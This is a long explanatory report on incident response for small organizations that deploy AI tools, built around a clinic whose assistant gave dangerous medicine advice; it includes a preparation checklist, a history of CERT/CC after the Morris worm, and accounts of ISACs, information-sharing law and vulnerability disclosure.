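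Part of the notification is urgent, although it comes late in the list of steps. The clinic knows of one dangerous answer, but there were probably around three in the 150 or so conversations about medicines during the three weeks before the phone call. A nurse reading one transcript a minute could check them all in two and a half hours. She should do this on the first day and telephone anyone at risk. The vendor could not do this for her because it does not know who takes warfarin.

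The clinic also needs to tell the vendor, probably its insurer, and any authority the law requires it to notify. Only the vendor can warn the other clinics that use the product. Nelson and colleagues observe that a provider may be able to use lessons from one customer's incident to prevent similar ones elsewhere, and they suggest that contracts specify what it may share. A vendor worried about its reputation has a reason to wait until it can announce a fix, and in the meantime patients at other clinics could be taking ibuprofen with warfarin.

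For the last step, CoSAI recommends a review within one or two weeks of resolving the incident, to improve the system rather than to assign blame. At an eight-person clinic, half an hour at a staff meeting would be enough. The useful questions are why it took three weeks to notice the fault, and whether anyone would have checked the assistant's answers if the vendor had announced the new model. The vendor should add the failed conversation to the tests it runs before every change of model, because the next upgrade could otherwise bring the fault back.

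### What the published frameworks offer a small deployer

The documents from CoSAI, the Japan AI Safety Institute, In-Q-Tel and NIST (the US standards institute) largely agree on these steps. They differ in which failures they cover and which staff they assume are available.

No one attacked the clinic, so its failure falls outside the scope of SP 800-61r3, in which Nelson and colleagues address only adverse cybersecurity events. CoSAI does count unexpected or harmful outputs as a type of incident, but all six of its sample playbooks (step-by-step procedures) deal with attacks, such as planted instructions and poisoned data. Even the Isle of Man's guidance, the most practical document here for a small organization, starts by having the organization sort the incident into one of five types, none of which fits an assistant that simply gives bad advice.

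In-Q-Tel and the Japan AI Safety Institute use broader definitions that would include the clinic. Brennen reports that 95% of the 169 AI incidents In-Q-Tel analyzed from between 1988 and 2021 involved no attacker, so the narrower definitions could miss most incidents. The sample came from press coverage and ended before chatbots were common, so the share today could be quite different. Still, attacks would have to be far more common now for a guide limited to them to cover most of what goes wrong at a clinic or a shop.

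Each document still contributes something the others lack. CoSAI is the most specific about evidence. It lists a dozen items to log, including the prompt, output, model version, retrieved documents and tool calls, and it matches containment measures to the type of system. The Japan AI Safety Institute provides two good questions for a buyer to ask about any product: how much can we see, and can we stop one part without stopping everything? In-Q-Tel's best idea is the containment plan, which a clinic could write on half a page. SP 800-61r3 is the most helpful on bringing in outsiders. It explains that incident handlers can be on staff, on contract, or available when needed from a parent organization or business partner, and that a contract should define who does what, including who has the authority to shut off a service.

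CoSAI's framework assumes the most staff. Its suggested response team includes AI engineers, data scientists, security analysts, lawyers and communications specialists, and it recommends quarterly discussion exercises. CoSAI's (2025) summary of the framework lists the intended readers as security leaders, analysts, AI engineers and compliance officers, none of whom the clinic employs. The Japan AI Safety Institute's book is mainly for executives and security teams. One paragraph covers smaller organizations, where an IT administrator may look after both security and AI, but the clinic has no IT administrator either. Much of the book describes a future in which another AI system diagnoses and contains incidents automatically, and the institute expects to publish detailed procedures later.

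In-Q-Tel's presentation lists nine topics for a response policy. A clinic manager could settle several in an afternoon, such as who makes decisions during an incident, but would struggle to write procedures for reproducing a failure or keeping a chain of custody over data. SP 800-61r3 is meant for organizations of any size, yet *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) describes SP 800-61's community as every organization's incident response teams. The current edition also leaves out detailed procedures, on the grounds that they change too fast for a fixed document. This is reasonable for a reader who already knows how to investigate an incident, but it gives a clinic manager a list of goals and few instructions.

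None of the four deals properly with the relationship between a small customer and its vendor. CoSAI divides responsibilities between "providers", such as model developers, and "consumers", who must manage prompts, filter outputs, monitor compliance and detect incidents. It counts both application developers and the organizations that use their products as consumers. The clinic and its vendor are therefore both consumers, although only the vendor can write the hidden instructions or filter the replies. The gap affects far larger organizations too. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in critical infrastructure, finds that existing frameworks offer operators limited guidance on models that a vendor controls.

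American officials are working on parts of this. In May 2026 Raunak and Cihon set out separate lines of work for attacks on AI and for AI-induced incidents. NIST's bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) shows that in November the update of SP 800-61 and the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users were still future work. The bulletin uses "SI" (super intelligence) for what NIST called AI in May. The newest US guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) from NIST, NSA and CISA, is mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents.

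Well-staffed organizations may not be ready either. Hengesbaugh (2026), a lawyer who advises companies on data and cybersecurity, writes in the opinion article *Thought for the week* that few organizations with a tested cyber plan have extended it to AI.

### A preparation list for a small deployer

A manager with no technical training could complete the page below in an afternoon or two, mostly by asking the vendor questions. It combines In-Q-Tel's containment plan and the Isle of Man's advice on contacts and off switches with Hengesbaugh's suggestion that vendor agreements should cover AI incidents. A small customer usually has to accept a vendor's standard terms, so some of the answers will be "no". It is better to learn this before signing, when another vendor might agree, than during an incident.

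1. **Our AI tools.** For each one, write down its name, the vendor, what it does, which records it can read or change, and who here looks after it. Include free chatbots that staff use for work.
2. **Off limits.** List the questions and tasks that each tool must leave to a person, such as advice on combining medicines.
3. **Who can switch it off.** Name one person and a deputy for every day the tool runs, weekends included. Neither needs to ask permission.
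4. **How to switch it off.** Write out the steps, with a picture of the screen. Note whether one feature can go off by itself, and the date someone last tried it.
5. **What we do instead.** Describe how the work continues by telephone or on paper for up to a month, and draft a short notice for the website.
6. **Whom to call.** Record the vendor's urgent number and its hours, our account number, and contacts for our IT provider (if any), insurer and regulator.
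7. **What to save.** Photograph the screen, export the transcripts, and write down the times. Do not cancel the account or clear the tool's history.
8. **What the vendor keeps.** Ask which records it holds (hidden instructions, model versions, retrieved documents, tool calls), for how long, and how to have them preserved in an emergency.
9. **What the vendor promises in writing.** Ask for notice before a change of model, a way back to the previous one, a maximum time to reply to an urgent report, and a warning when another customer has a serious failure.
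10. **How we find the people affected.** Name who will search past conversations, who will contact people, and who here is qualified to judge whether an answer was harmful.
11. **Our test questions.** Keep about twenty realistic conversations with known correct answers, and run them each month and after any change. They will catch common faults and miss most of the rare ones.
12. **Last rehearsal.** Once a year, spend twenty minutes pretending that the tool has failed, and note the date and anything on this page that turned out to be wrong.

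## How did emergency response teams grow after the Morris worm?

A manager who completes that page still has nobody to call if the vendor does not answer. The people who ran computers on the early internet had a similar problem until late 1988, when a few part-time staff at a university institute began taking their calls. By 2010, an international forum that grew from this work had member teams on every inhabited continent.

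### What the worm did

At about 5 p.m. on Wednesday, November 2, 1988, a program began copying itself from a computer at Cornell University to other machines. Its author, a graduate student named Robert Morris, had meant it as a harmless experiment, according to *Trusting Infrastructure* (Slayton and Clarke, 2020), a history of incident response.

Spafford, in *The Internet Worm Incident*, a technical report from Purdue University, explains how the worm got into machines. Many administrators had left a debugging option switched on in sendmail, the program that delivered their email. This let a message carry commands for the receiving machine to run. Another program, fingerd, answered requests for information about a machine's users. It set aside 512 bytes of memory for each request but never checked the request's length. The worm sent 536 bytes, and the extra bytes overwrote memory, which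 let the worm run its own commands. The worm also guessed passwords and moved between machines that accepted each other's users without a password.

The worm did its damage without deleting files, by reinfecting the same machines until they could do little besides run it. Each copy was supposed to check for others on the same machine so that one of them would eventually quit, but one in seven skipped the check and kept running. Spafford thinks this was probably the main reason machines became overloaded.

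The usual estimate is that the worm infected 6,000 of the 60,000 computers on the internet. GAO's *Computer Security* (1989), a report by the US Congress's auditors, traces this figure to an estimate at MIT that 10% of its machines had been infected. Somebody then reportedly applied that percentage to the whole internet. But the worm could infect only two makes of computer running certain versions of Unix, and other sites may have had fewer of them than MIT did. A Harvard researcher who asked users over the network put the total between 1,000 and 3,000. GAO found no official count, partly because no organization was responsible for making one, and the same is true of AI failures at small organizations today.

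### Two days of improvised repairs

Nobody was in charge of the response. Programmers at the University of California, Berkeley, noticed an unusual load on one of their machines on Wednesday evening and sent out a first patch for sendmail just before six the next morning, Eastern time. People at MIT, Purdue and elsewhere analyzed the worm and shared their findings by telephone and email. Berkeley also had help from visiting Unix experts who "luckily happened to be in town" for a workshop, according to the hour-by-hour account in the Department of Defense's *Summary Report of the Executive After Action Assessment Team* (1988). By Friday evening the worm was gone from most sites.

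This worked well for people who knew one another but much less well for everyone else. Early on Thursday a Harvard programmer, whom Morris had telephoned, posted an anonymous warning with brief instructions for stopping the worm. The network was so overloaded that the warning took more than 24 hours to spread. At Purdue, Spafford could not read Berkeley's message at first because the worm had swamped the machines there. Many sites had disconnected from the internet, which stopped the infection but cut them off from the repairs.

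Los Alamos National Laboratory had no Unix expert on site. Its staff received conflicting advice, could not tell which fixes worked or who had written them, and did not get the first patch until Thursday evening. Although Los Alamos was one of the best-funded laboratories in the world, for those two days it was in roughly the same position as the clinic with the faulty booking assistant. A Defense Communications Agency account cited by GAO reports that users who found the worm often did not know whom to tell.

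### From the post-mortem to a team

On November 8 the National Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency (NSA), held a post-mortem meeting. It had more than 75 participants according to its proceedings, or about 50 according to Spafford. They agreed unanimously on 11 recommendations. The most important was a single center where site managers could report problems and get solutions at any hour, although someone with a beeper would be enough at night. They also wanted a response team whose members had agreed in advance to help, because the skills needed were specific to each system and often existed only at the vendor. The participants credited an "old boy network" of computer scientists, rather than government staff, with stopping the worm, and warned that the government would need this network's trust.

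On the same day, William Scherlis and Stephen Squires sent a memo to their director at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon agency that had built the internet's first network. They proposed a "National Computer Infection Action Team". A small core staff would keep a list of experts, run a toll-free number, and maintain a computer that people could dial into if the internet failed. Leading programmers from industry, government and universities would do the difficult technical work. They would serve fixed terms, and serving would be considered an honor. The team would also check rumors, since a hoax about a coming virus had already caused a lot of needless defensive work that year. Scherlis and Squires added that any formal system had to be at least as efficient as the informal one it replaced.

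By mid-November, about two weeks after the worm, DARPA had set up the Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research center. Slayton and Clarke report that DARPA and the institute began with only a "handshake agreement" and put Richard Pethia, a manager at the institute, in charge. They date the press release announcing the team to December 6 and say the first call came that night. One surviving copy is dated December 13, so it may be a later reissue.

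In the release, DARPA (1988) argued that no single organization could keep the necessary expertise in-house, because there were too many kinds of networks and computers, each with its own weaknesses. Experts in many places would therefore solve the problems, and the center at Carnegie Mellon would connect them and coordinate their work. The argument applies at least as well to AI. Finding out why the clinic's assistant recommended ibuprofen required knowledge of the model, the vendor's hidden instructions and the drugs, and no organization in the story had all three.

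The Department of Defense had wanted a larger, national center directed jointly by NSA and the government's standards institute, with the Carnegie Mellon team, CERT/CC, as its prototype. The Department of Homeland Security did not create US-CERT, a national coordination point, until September 2003. Carnegie Mellon University's *U.S. Department of Homeland Security Announces Partnership with Carnegie Mellon's CERT* shows that US-CERT began as a partnership with CERT/CC, which was still operating.

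### From one team to many

By the end of the first week, Pethia had found four people at the institute who could work on the project part-time. Some had no background in security. Mark Zajicek, who had studied electrical engineering and bioengineering, answered the telephone, wrote down the details and passed them to a colleague with the right knowledge. Georgia Killcrece, Pethia's administrative assistant, saw how this worked, decided she could do it too, and later became a leader in helping other teams start.

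In June 1989 GAO described a center with five staff and more than 100 outside specialists on call. GAO gave no budget but reported that the center expected to rely on DARPA until internet users recognized the center's value and other funding appeared, probably within three to five years. That estimate was optimistic, since DARPA was still sponsoring the institute in 1996, when Pethia testified to a Senate subcommittee.

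The workload grew much faster than anyone could have hired staff. The incident counts below come from CERT/CC, as reproduced in CDRinfo's *CERT/CC Statistics 1988-2004*.

| Year | Incidents reported to CERT/CC | Other teams |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 6 | None yet |
| 1989 | 132 | The US Department of Energy starts its own team |
| 1990 | 252 | Eleven teams, including CERT/CC, form an alliance |
| 1993 | 1,334 | The alliance, now called FIRST, has 21 members, five of them outside the US |
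| 1996 | 2,573 | FIRST has 59 members, 17 of them outside the US |
| 2000 | 21,756 | A European service begins vetting teams |
| 2003 | 137,529 | Fifteen teams found an Asia-Pacific forum |

CERT/CC's incident counts are a poor measure of harm because one incident could involve a single site or thousands. CERT/CC stopped publishing the counts in 2004 because automated attacks had become so common that the totals were little guide to their scope or impact. The counts also leave out unreported incidents. Howard (1998), in *Security Incidents on the Internet*, studied 4,299 incidents from CERT/CC's records for 1989 to 1995 and estimated that most or all severe incidents were reported to CERT/CC, but perhaps only a little over a third of those that were merely above average in length and number of sites.

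The most encouraging year was 1995, when the number of incidents rose by only 3%. The CERT Coordination Center gave several reasons: some sites were reporting to newer teams instead, some sites it had helped before were handling repeat incidents themselves, and its staff had become better at recognizing when several reports were about the same incident.

DARPA had always expected there to be many teams. Pethia told the Senate that networks were too large, and their users too varied, for one organization to serve everyone. But separate teams could easily duplicate work or miss a connection. Later in 1989 a worm called WANK spread through DECnet, a different network. Computer scientists at several sites analyzed it independently, and small errors kept them from realizing they were all looking at the same worm. The following year CERT/CC and ten other teams set up the "CERT System" to share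 information. The name suggested an organization centered on the American team, so in 1992 the group became the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, or FIRST. To join, a new team needed a nomination from a member and approval from two-thirds of the steering committee.

National and regional teams often began after an embarrassing local problem. Denmark's research network got a response team in 1991, after a Danish computing center helped catch two hackers who had tried to get into NASA's computers. In 1992, hackers used computers at three Australian universities to attack American and European government sites. NASA subsidized Australia's internet connection, so the universities risked losing research funding if they could not stop such attacks. The Australian government refused to pay for a response team, but the universities started one anyway, and it soon served the whole country.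 Japan and Korea set up teams modeled on CERT/CC in 1996. South American teams joined FIRST from 2002 and African teams from 2010.

EuroCERT, a pilot project to coordinate Europe's teams centrally, ran from 1997 to 1999 and failed. Some teams found it too "top-down" and saw it as a competitor, and the teams never agreed on whether it should pass on messages or work on incidents. Two experienced responders replaced it with a much lighter service that lists teams and, for a fee, checks whether they follow good practice. By 2006 it had listed 92 teams and accredited 48.

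### What a coordination center does on a case

An administrator who found an intruder in the early 1990s could call CERT/CC at any hour. Whoever answered took down the details and then, usually during working hours, found someone who understood that type of system. The center then helped the administrator work out how the intruder got in and how to close the gap. It contacted other sites with the same problem, pressed the vendor for a repair, and involved the police where necessary. Once a repair or workaround existed, it could publish an advisory with instructions for everyone.

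Administrators still had to do the repairs themselves. CERT/CC's staff rarely worked on a victim's machine, and GAO notes that the center had no authority over anyone, so it could only make recommendations. It increasingly asked for reports by encrypted email or fax instead of by telephone, because written details let it give better help. Written reporting suits a university computing department but not a receptionist who doesn't know which details matter.

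A center with good contacts could have cut much of PocketOS's two-day wait for the right person at Railway. It could also have obtained a fix for the dental practice and warned other customers, but the practice's own staff would still have had to find the patients at risk.

### Reports in, little out

By 1994 some users had lost patience with CERT/CC. On Bugtraq, a mailing list where people published security flaws openly, Todd (1994) complained in *Re* that the center passed reports secretly to vendors and was satisfied whether or not they fixed anything. "That's why we don't bother reporting to CERT anymore," Todd wrote. When CERT/CC later changed its policy on publishing flaws, the security specialist Russ Cooper told Government Technology that the center was responding to a long-standing suspicion that it shared what it learned only with vendors.

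Vixie (1994), in *Re*, defended the center a few hours after Todd's message. He argued that telling vendors about a flaw before others learned of it was a good service, even if some vendors ignored the warning. Spafford pointed out that most intruders could read the announcements too, and that many administrators had probably used Unix for less than a year and needed instructions they could follow without further help. Pethia stated in 1996 that CERT/CC's official policy was not to publish a flaw until a repair or workaround was ready, unless there was a major threat, because in its experience working with vendors on repairs was the best way to make users' systems more secure.

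The center's own figures partly support the critics. In 1995 it received an average of 35 reports of new vulnerabilities per quarter, or about 140 for the year, and published 18 advisories. Some reports were no doubt duplicates or mistakes, and one advisory could cover several flaws, but a person who sent in a report had a good chance of never seeing any result. The center had good reason to keep the details of flaws secret, but it should have told people what it had done with their reports, which it could have done without showing intruders how to exploit the flaws.

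The center was later criticized for telling too many people about security flaws. Internet News' *Security Flaw Finder Severs Ties with CERT* reports that the head of an 11-person security firm cut ties with CERT/CC because it gave early warnings to members of an industry alliance, including Boeing and FedEx. CERT/CC's manager replied that the warnings gave administrators time to defend their systems. They may have, but a small business such as a dental practice would not have received them.

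### Which conditions carry over to AI

The Morris worm struck many institutions on the same night with the same symptoms. One victim was the Pentagon, which could pay for a remedy. AI failures have mostly come one at a time. The closest equivalent would be a bad update to a model that thousands of products use. Even then, a clinic would see dangerous advice and a shop would see wrong prices, and neither would have reason to connect the two. Experts missed a similar connection with the WANK worm. A shared shock is therefore possible but could easily go unrecognized. Response teams may also form without one, since the Danish and Australian teams grew out of much smaller incidents.

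The example of a trusted host applies better to AI. Carnegie Mellon, which hosted CERT/CC, did not compete with the vendors. Most of CERT/CC's first staff were outside the old boy network, so people had to learn to trust the institution instead of their friends. The university already has a team for AI security, but its task may be harder than CERT/CC's was because AI developers compete with one another and hold much of the evidence. In the 1990s, a FIRST task force similarly predicted that competition and confidentiality agreements would make it hard for commercial teams to cooperate.

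The response-team model is also easy to copy. CERT/CC's staff helped write a handbook for new teams in 1998, and European responders developed a two-day course. One of the course's organizers estimates that at least half of their colleagues have taken it. EuroCERT's failure suggests that an AI version should support existing teams before it tries to direct them.

The users are the biggest difference between the internet of 1988 and AI today. CERIAS's *Reflecting on the Internet Worm at 35* (2023), an essay from Purdue's security research center, estimates that only a few thousand people worked in systems administration and security in 1988. GAO found that many managed their systems part-time, between research projects, and that some could not tell that the worm had attacked them. Still, a site normally had someone whose job included managing the computers, and CERT/CC could send that person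 instructions. This became less common as the internet spread. The FIRST task force expected more victims with "little or no understanding" of security, and it expected private companies to provide much of the help they would need, for a fee. Small deployers of AI are starting from the same position as those later victims.

Software was also easier to inspect than an AI model is, but only for people who had its source code, the human-readable version of a program. Berkeley supplied its code, while most vendors kept theirs secret. When intruders exploited another flaw later in 1988, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had to wait for a vendor's patch, as the clinic had to wait for its vendor. Once an expert had the code, though, the cause was plain. The worm overflowed one program by sending it 536 bytes when it had room for 512, and the repair was to check the length. Even with full access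 to its own model, an AI developer usually has no such line of code to correct, and may need hundreds of test conversations to learn whether a repair has worked.

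## How do information sharing centers work, and do they help small members?

An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) works for its members, which tend to face the same attackers, whereas CERT/CC took reports from anyone on the internet. If one hospital finds a fake login page aimed at its staff, the ISAC can warn other hospitals before the attacker reaches them. A small clinic could receive the same warning but would need somebody who could act on it.

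### From one directive to 28 centers

On May 22, 1998, President Bill Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 63 (PDD-63), a plan to protect services such as banking, water and electric power from attack. The directive paired each sector with a federal agency, such as the Treasury for banks. It also proposed a center to gather companies' reports, remove sensitive details and pass warnings to industry and government, but left the design to the private sector. The government then asked each sector to set up its own organization, and some did as early as 1999, according to the National Council of ISACs' *About ISACs*. The financial sector was one of them. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, counted four centers in an early article on the directive.

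An information sharing center can serve its members well without warning outsiders. In May 2000, the financial sector's center learned of ILOVEYOU, a virus that spread by email, hours before the government did. The center did not directly alert the relevant agencies, according to the think tank CNAS in *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026), and the virus reached an estimated 10% of internet-connected devices.

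The National Council of ISACs, a coordinating body formed in 2003, has 28 member organizations, and the US government plans another center for AI. At least one member, CyberShare, is meant for small companies. It serves small broadband providers and joined the council in 2021. Unlike a dental practice, though, even a small broadband provider has someone who runs its network.

### One warning, from report to delivery

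Suppose six employees at a hospital receive an email that seems to come from the vendor of its booking software. A link in the email leads to a copy of the vendor's login page, and one employee types in a password. The hospital's security analyst sends its ISAC the page's web address, the email's subject line, the times and the employee's name.

Each center has its own procedures. The best documented are those of Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free service that many ISACs can feed into. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, has run it since 2016. An "indicator" is a technical sign of an attack, such as the fake page's web address. *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a report by the Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General (DHS OIG), describes the steps.

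Software first searches the report for personal information and sends anything suspicious to a human reviewer. The employee's name is removed because other hospitals don't need it, but the web address is kept. CISA also removes the source's identity, so recipients learn about the fake page but not which hospital fell for it.

The warning then carries a Traffic Light Protocol label, which sets how far recipients may share it. FIRST, the international forum of response teams, maintains the protocol. Red restricts the warning to the people in the exchange. Amber lets recipients share it with people in their own organization and its clients who need to know. Green allows sharing within the wider community but not with the public, and clear sets no limit.

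Finally, the system delivers the warning as a file in a standard format that security equipment can read. At a large hospital, the firewall could block the fake page within minutes without anyone opening an email.

The eight-person clinic has no such equipment. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), an organization that wants to join AIS must sign an agreement, set up a server and connect it to its security tools. CISA officials told DHS OIG that even connected organizations struggle to pick out the indicators that matter to their sector, and some avoid using unsorted data.

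If the ISAC also sends a bulletin in plain English, the clinic's manager can tell the staff not to open the email and ask the clinic's IT contractor to block the address. But the amber label, read literally, allows sharing with an organization's clients but not its suppliers, so the manager might need permission to forward the bulletin to the contractor.

A center can help a small member more by acting on a warning itself than by just passing it on. MS-ISAC, the center for state and local governments, offered a service that blocked connections to known malicious addresses, so a school could benefit without anyone there reading the warnings. In 2024 the service blocked an average of 3.3 million requests per member organization, according to the Center for Internet Security's *MS-ISAC*. This is the operator's own count, and it doesn't measure how many break-ins the service prevented, because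 one infected machine can make the same request thousands of times. MS-ISAC has since begun charging for membership and lost many members.

Nobody could block the clinic's bad medicine advice this way, because it came from a product the clinic wanted to use. A plain warning would work quite well, though. "This assistant is giving dangerous answers about combining medicines, so switch that feature off" is easier to follow than most security bulletins. The manager only needs to know which product the clinic has and how to turn the feature off. Getting another clinic, or the vendor, to send the warning is harder.

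### Why members report too little

A member that reports an incident does the work and takes the risk, while most of the benefit goes to others. Suppose an ISAC has 200 members, and a report costs the sender $3,000 in staff time, legal review and possible embarrassment. If the report saves each other member an average of $50, the total benefit is $9,950, more than three times the cost. The sender gets none of this and is $3,000 better off not reporting. If every member reasons this way, the center receives no reports to pass on.

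Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn's *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003) models how sharing security information affects firms. In the model, sharing lets each firm reach a given level of security for less money, so everyone could gain. But without a reward for sharing, each firm tries to use the others' information while withholding its own, and firms together invest too little in security.

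Inside a company, the disagreement is often between security staff and lawyers. In Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cuts Imperil Private Sector Cybersecurity Cooperation*, David Anderson, a security officer at the travel company Travel + Leisure, describes a "major tension" between responding quickly to a threat and keeping legal protection. Fear of lawsuits can't be the whole explanation. CISA officials told DHS OIG that federal agencies, which have no shareholders or competitors, were also reluctant to share. Some did not want to use staff time to prepare information for outsiders, and others thought they had nothing new to offer.

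A small clinic usually has nothing new to report about cyberattacks because it can't detect them, but it may have new information about AI failures. The nurse who took the call about bruising, for example, knew something that neither the vendor nor any large hospital knew. An ISAC for AI failures would therefore need reports from its smallest members, who have the least time to write them.

### The record of automated sharing

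Automation should make contributing easier, so the history of Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) is relevant to the theory. The figures below, from the DHS Inspector General, count both indicators and "defensive measures", which are ways to detect or stop an attack.

| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
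| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The volume of shared items mostly reflects the decisions of two contributors. It collapsed in 2022 because a federal partner stopped taking part after supplying about nine million items. It recovered in 2024 because a private cybersecurity platform joined that March and supplied 89% of the collection open to all participants and 83% of the one for federal agencies. Without the platform, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million. The platform added more than four million items to each collection, and if these were the same items, the total counts them twice.

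The number of participants fell by 65% between 2020 and 2024. The inspector general mainly blames CISA for doing too little to recruit and keep them, and FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* shows that an earlier audit reached much the same conclusion. An audit covering 2017 and 2018 also found limited progress on quality, which DHS OIG attributed to how few participants contributed, delays in receiving technical standards, and a staff shortage. DHS OIG (2022) again found limited progress for 2019 and 2020. Many commercial security products still didn't fully support the formats AIS used, so some recipients couldn't load the warnings into their own tools.

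This fits the theory that most members prefer to receive information rather than share it, but it doesn't prove it, because participants may have left over poor warnings or awkward software. The 2024 recovery is more informative. The new platform passes on indicators as its own customers contribute data, so each additional report takes it little effort. An AI vendor with hundreds of customers could collect failure reports in a similar way, although it would be reporting on its own product.

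It is hard to say whether AIS was worth the money. Running it cost about $1 million a month, or roughly $114,000 a year for each participant in 2024. The per-participant figure overstates the cost per organization helped, because some participants are ISACs that can pass warnings to their members. The auditors asked 135 participants for their views, and only 10 responded, though they found the service useful.

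### What the 2015 Act protects

Congress tried to reduce the legal risk with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The Act lets companies share indicators and defensive measures with the government and with one another, provided they first remove personal information unrelated to the threat. According to the Congressional Research Service and the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), it offers four main protections:

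- **Antitrust.** Competing companies can exchange warnings without breaking the laws against collusion.
- **Lawsuits.** Nobody can successfully sue a company for sharing information in the way the Act allows.
- **Public records.** Journalists and rivals cannot get the shared information through freedom of information requests.
- **Regulation.** The Act restricts how regulators can use what a company has shared.

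The second protection covers only the act of sharing. The hospital in the example could warn others about the fake login page, but its patients could still sue over the stolen data.

As of early December 2026, the Act is in force but will expire on December 11 unless Congress extends it again. It has already lapsed twice, from October 1 to November 12, 2025, and from January 31 to February 3, 2026 (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). Banks, utilities and other industries want it renewed through 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has blocked any long renewal that lacks a provision against government pressure on social media companies.

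The lapses seem to have done less damage than some people expected. A congressional staffer quoted by CNAS estimated that expiry might cut the flow of threat information by 80 to 90 percent. Michael Daniel, who co-wrote the CNAS article, leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a membership body for sharing threat information. By October he had not seen "too much change", according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), though the uncertainty may have discouraged new organizations from starting to share. Both lapses were short, and companies could reasonably expect Congress to restore the law, so a permanent expiry might do more harm.

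### The dispute over ANCHOR-CI

The government also runs councils where officials and infrastructure companies discuss threats in person. These met under the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) from 2006 until DHS abolished it in March 2025. The oil and gas industry then stopped sharing its cyber working group's findings with the government, according to *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026), a brief from FDD, a Washington research institute. On July 1, 2026, DHS launched a replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI).

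Critics say the new councils lack the liability protection that CIPAC gave. Errol Weiss, chief security officer of the health sector's ISAC, told Smart Cities Dive that industry leaders had "counted on the legal protections" in CIPAC to talk frankly about vulnerabilities. WaterISAC's *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration* makes the same complaint. FDD, however, says CIPAC's legal protections have been preserved.

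The documents partly support FDD. DHS's *Notice of the Renewal of the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2023) states that CIPAC was exempt from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires many advisory meetings to be public. ANCHOR-CI has the same exemption, according to the official notice quoted in CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*. In CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, a former CISA official treats this exemption as CIPAC's legal basis and adds that it never shielded records from freedom of information requests.

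The lost protection may therefore have rested partly on a shared belief rather than on written terms. An official told CyberScoop that CIPAC provided a "very understood and very counted-on liability shield". The belief still mattered because executives spoke openly while they held it. DHS could settle much of the argument by publishing exactly which risks the new councils cover.

### A malfunction with no attacker

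If the clinic's manager used an ISAC to warn other clinics about the assistant's advice on ibuprofen, the 2015 Act probably wouldn't protect the report. Nobody attacked the assistant, and its advice didn't get past a security control. The Act's definitions concern threats to the security of computer systems and weaknesses that could help someone get past a security control. AIS similarly defines an indicator as a sign that an attack is imminent or underway, or that a compromise may already have occurred.

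ANCHOR-CI is a little more flexible. The notice refers to "security and operational risks", so a council could probably discuss AI malfunctions in private. But an exemption from open-meeting rules would not protect a vendor whose admission was later used in a lawsuit. The manager of a small clinic is also unlikely to attend.

The manager can still send the warning. Without the Act, ordinary law applies, and the main risks are revealing something about the patient, breaking a confidentiality clause in the vendor's contract, or getting a fact wrong. A short, accurate report with the patient's details removed avoids most of these risks. The vendor faces a greater risk, because anyone the assistant has harmed could use a warning to all its customers as evidence. Experts told GAO that uncertainty over liability is a key reason for reluctance to share information about AI tools, according to Bureaucracy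 Times' account of GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026).

The AI amendments under discussion would not help much here because they still assume an attacker. According to Roll Call, Daniel thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what companies need for AI, but that Congress should add terms for threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model by training another on its answers. CNAS also proposes protecting reports of distillation.

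An organization without experts may not know whether an attacker caused a failure. The Act would probably protect a report of an attacker's planted instruction, but probably not a report of a bad update with the same symptoms. The clinic's manager would need a diagnosis to know whether the law protects the report, but may be sending it because nobody at the clinic can diagnose the problem.

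## How did coordinated vulnerability disclosure develop, and does it fit AI flaws?

An ISAC can warn a clinic about a dangerous product, but someone still has to fix it. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) gives the vendor time to fix a flaw before it becomes public. Security researchers and vendors spent much of the 1990s arguing about how much time a vendor should get and what to do if it ignored the report.

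### From secrecy to deadlines

CERT/CC usually waited for a fix before publishing a flaw. Critics on the Bugtraq mailing list thought this let vendors postpone fixes indefinitely, so they published full details of flaws, sometimes with working attack code. This pushed vendors to act faster and let skilled administrators take precautions, but it also helped intruders who read the list.

Two compromises appeared in 2000. A researcher known as Rain Forest Puppy published a policy that gave a vendor five working days to answer a report. If the vendor replied and stayed in touch, the researcher would hold back the details. In October CERT/CC announced that it would normally publish a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. CERT/CC's rule gave unresponsive vendors more time, but it put more pressure on vendors that replied without fixing the flaw.

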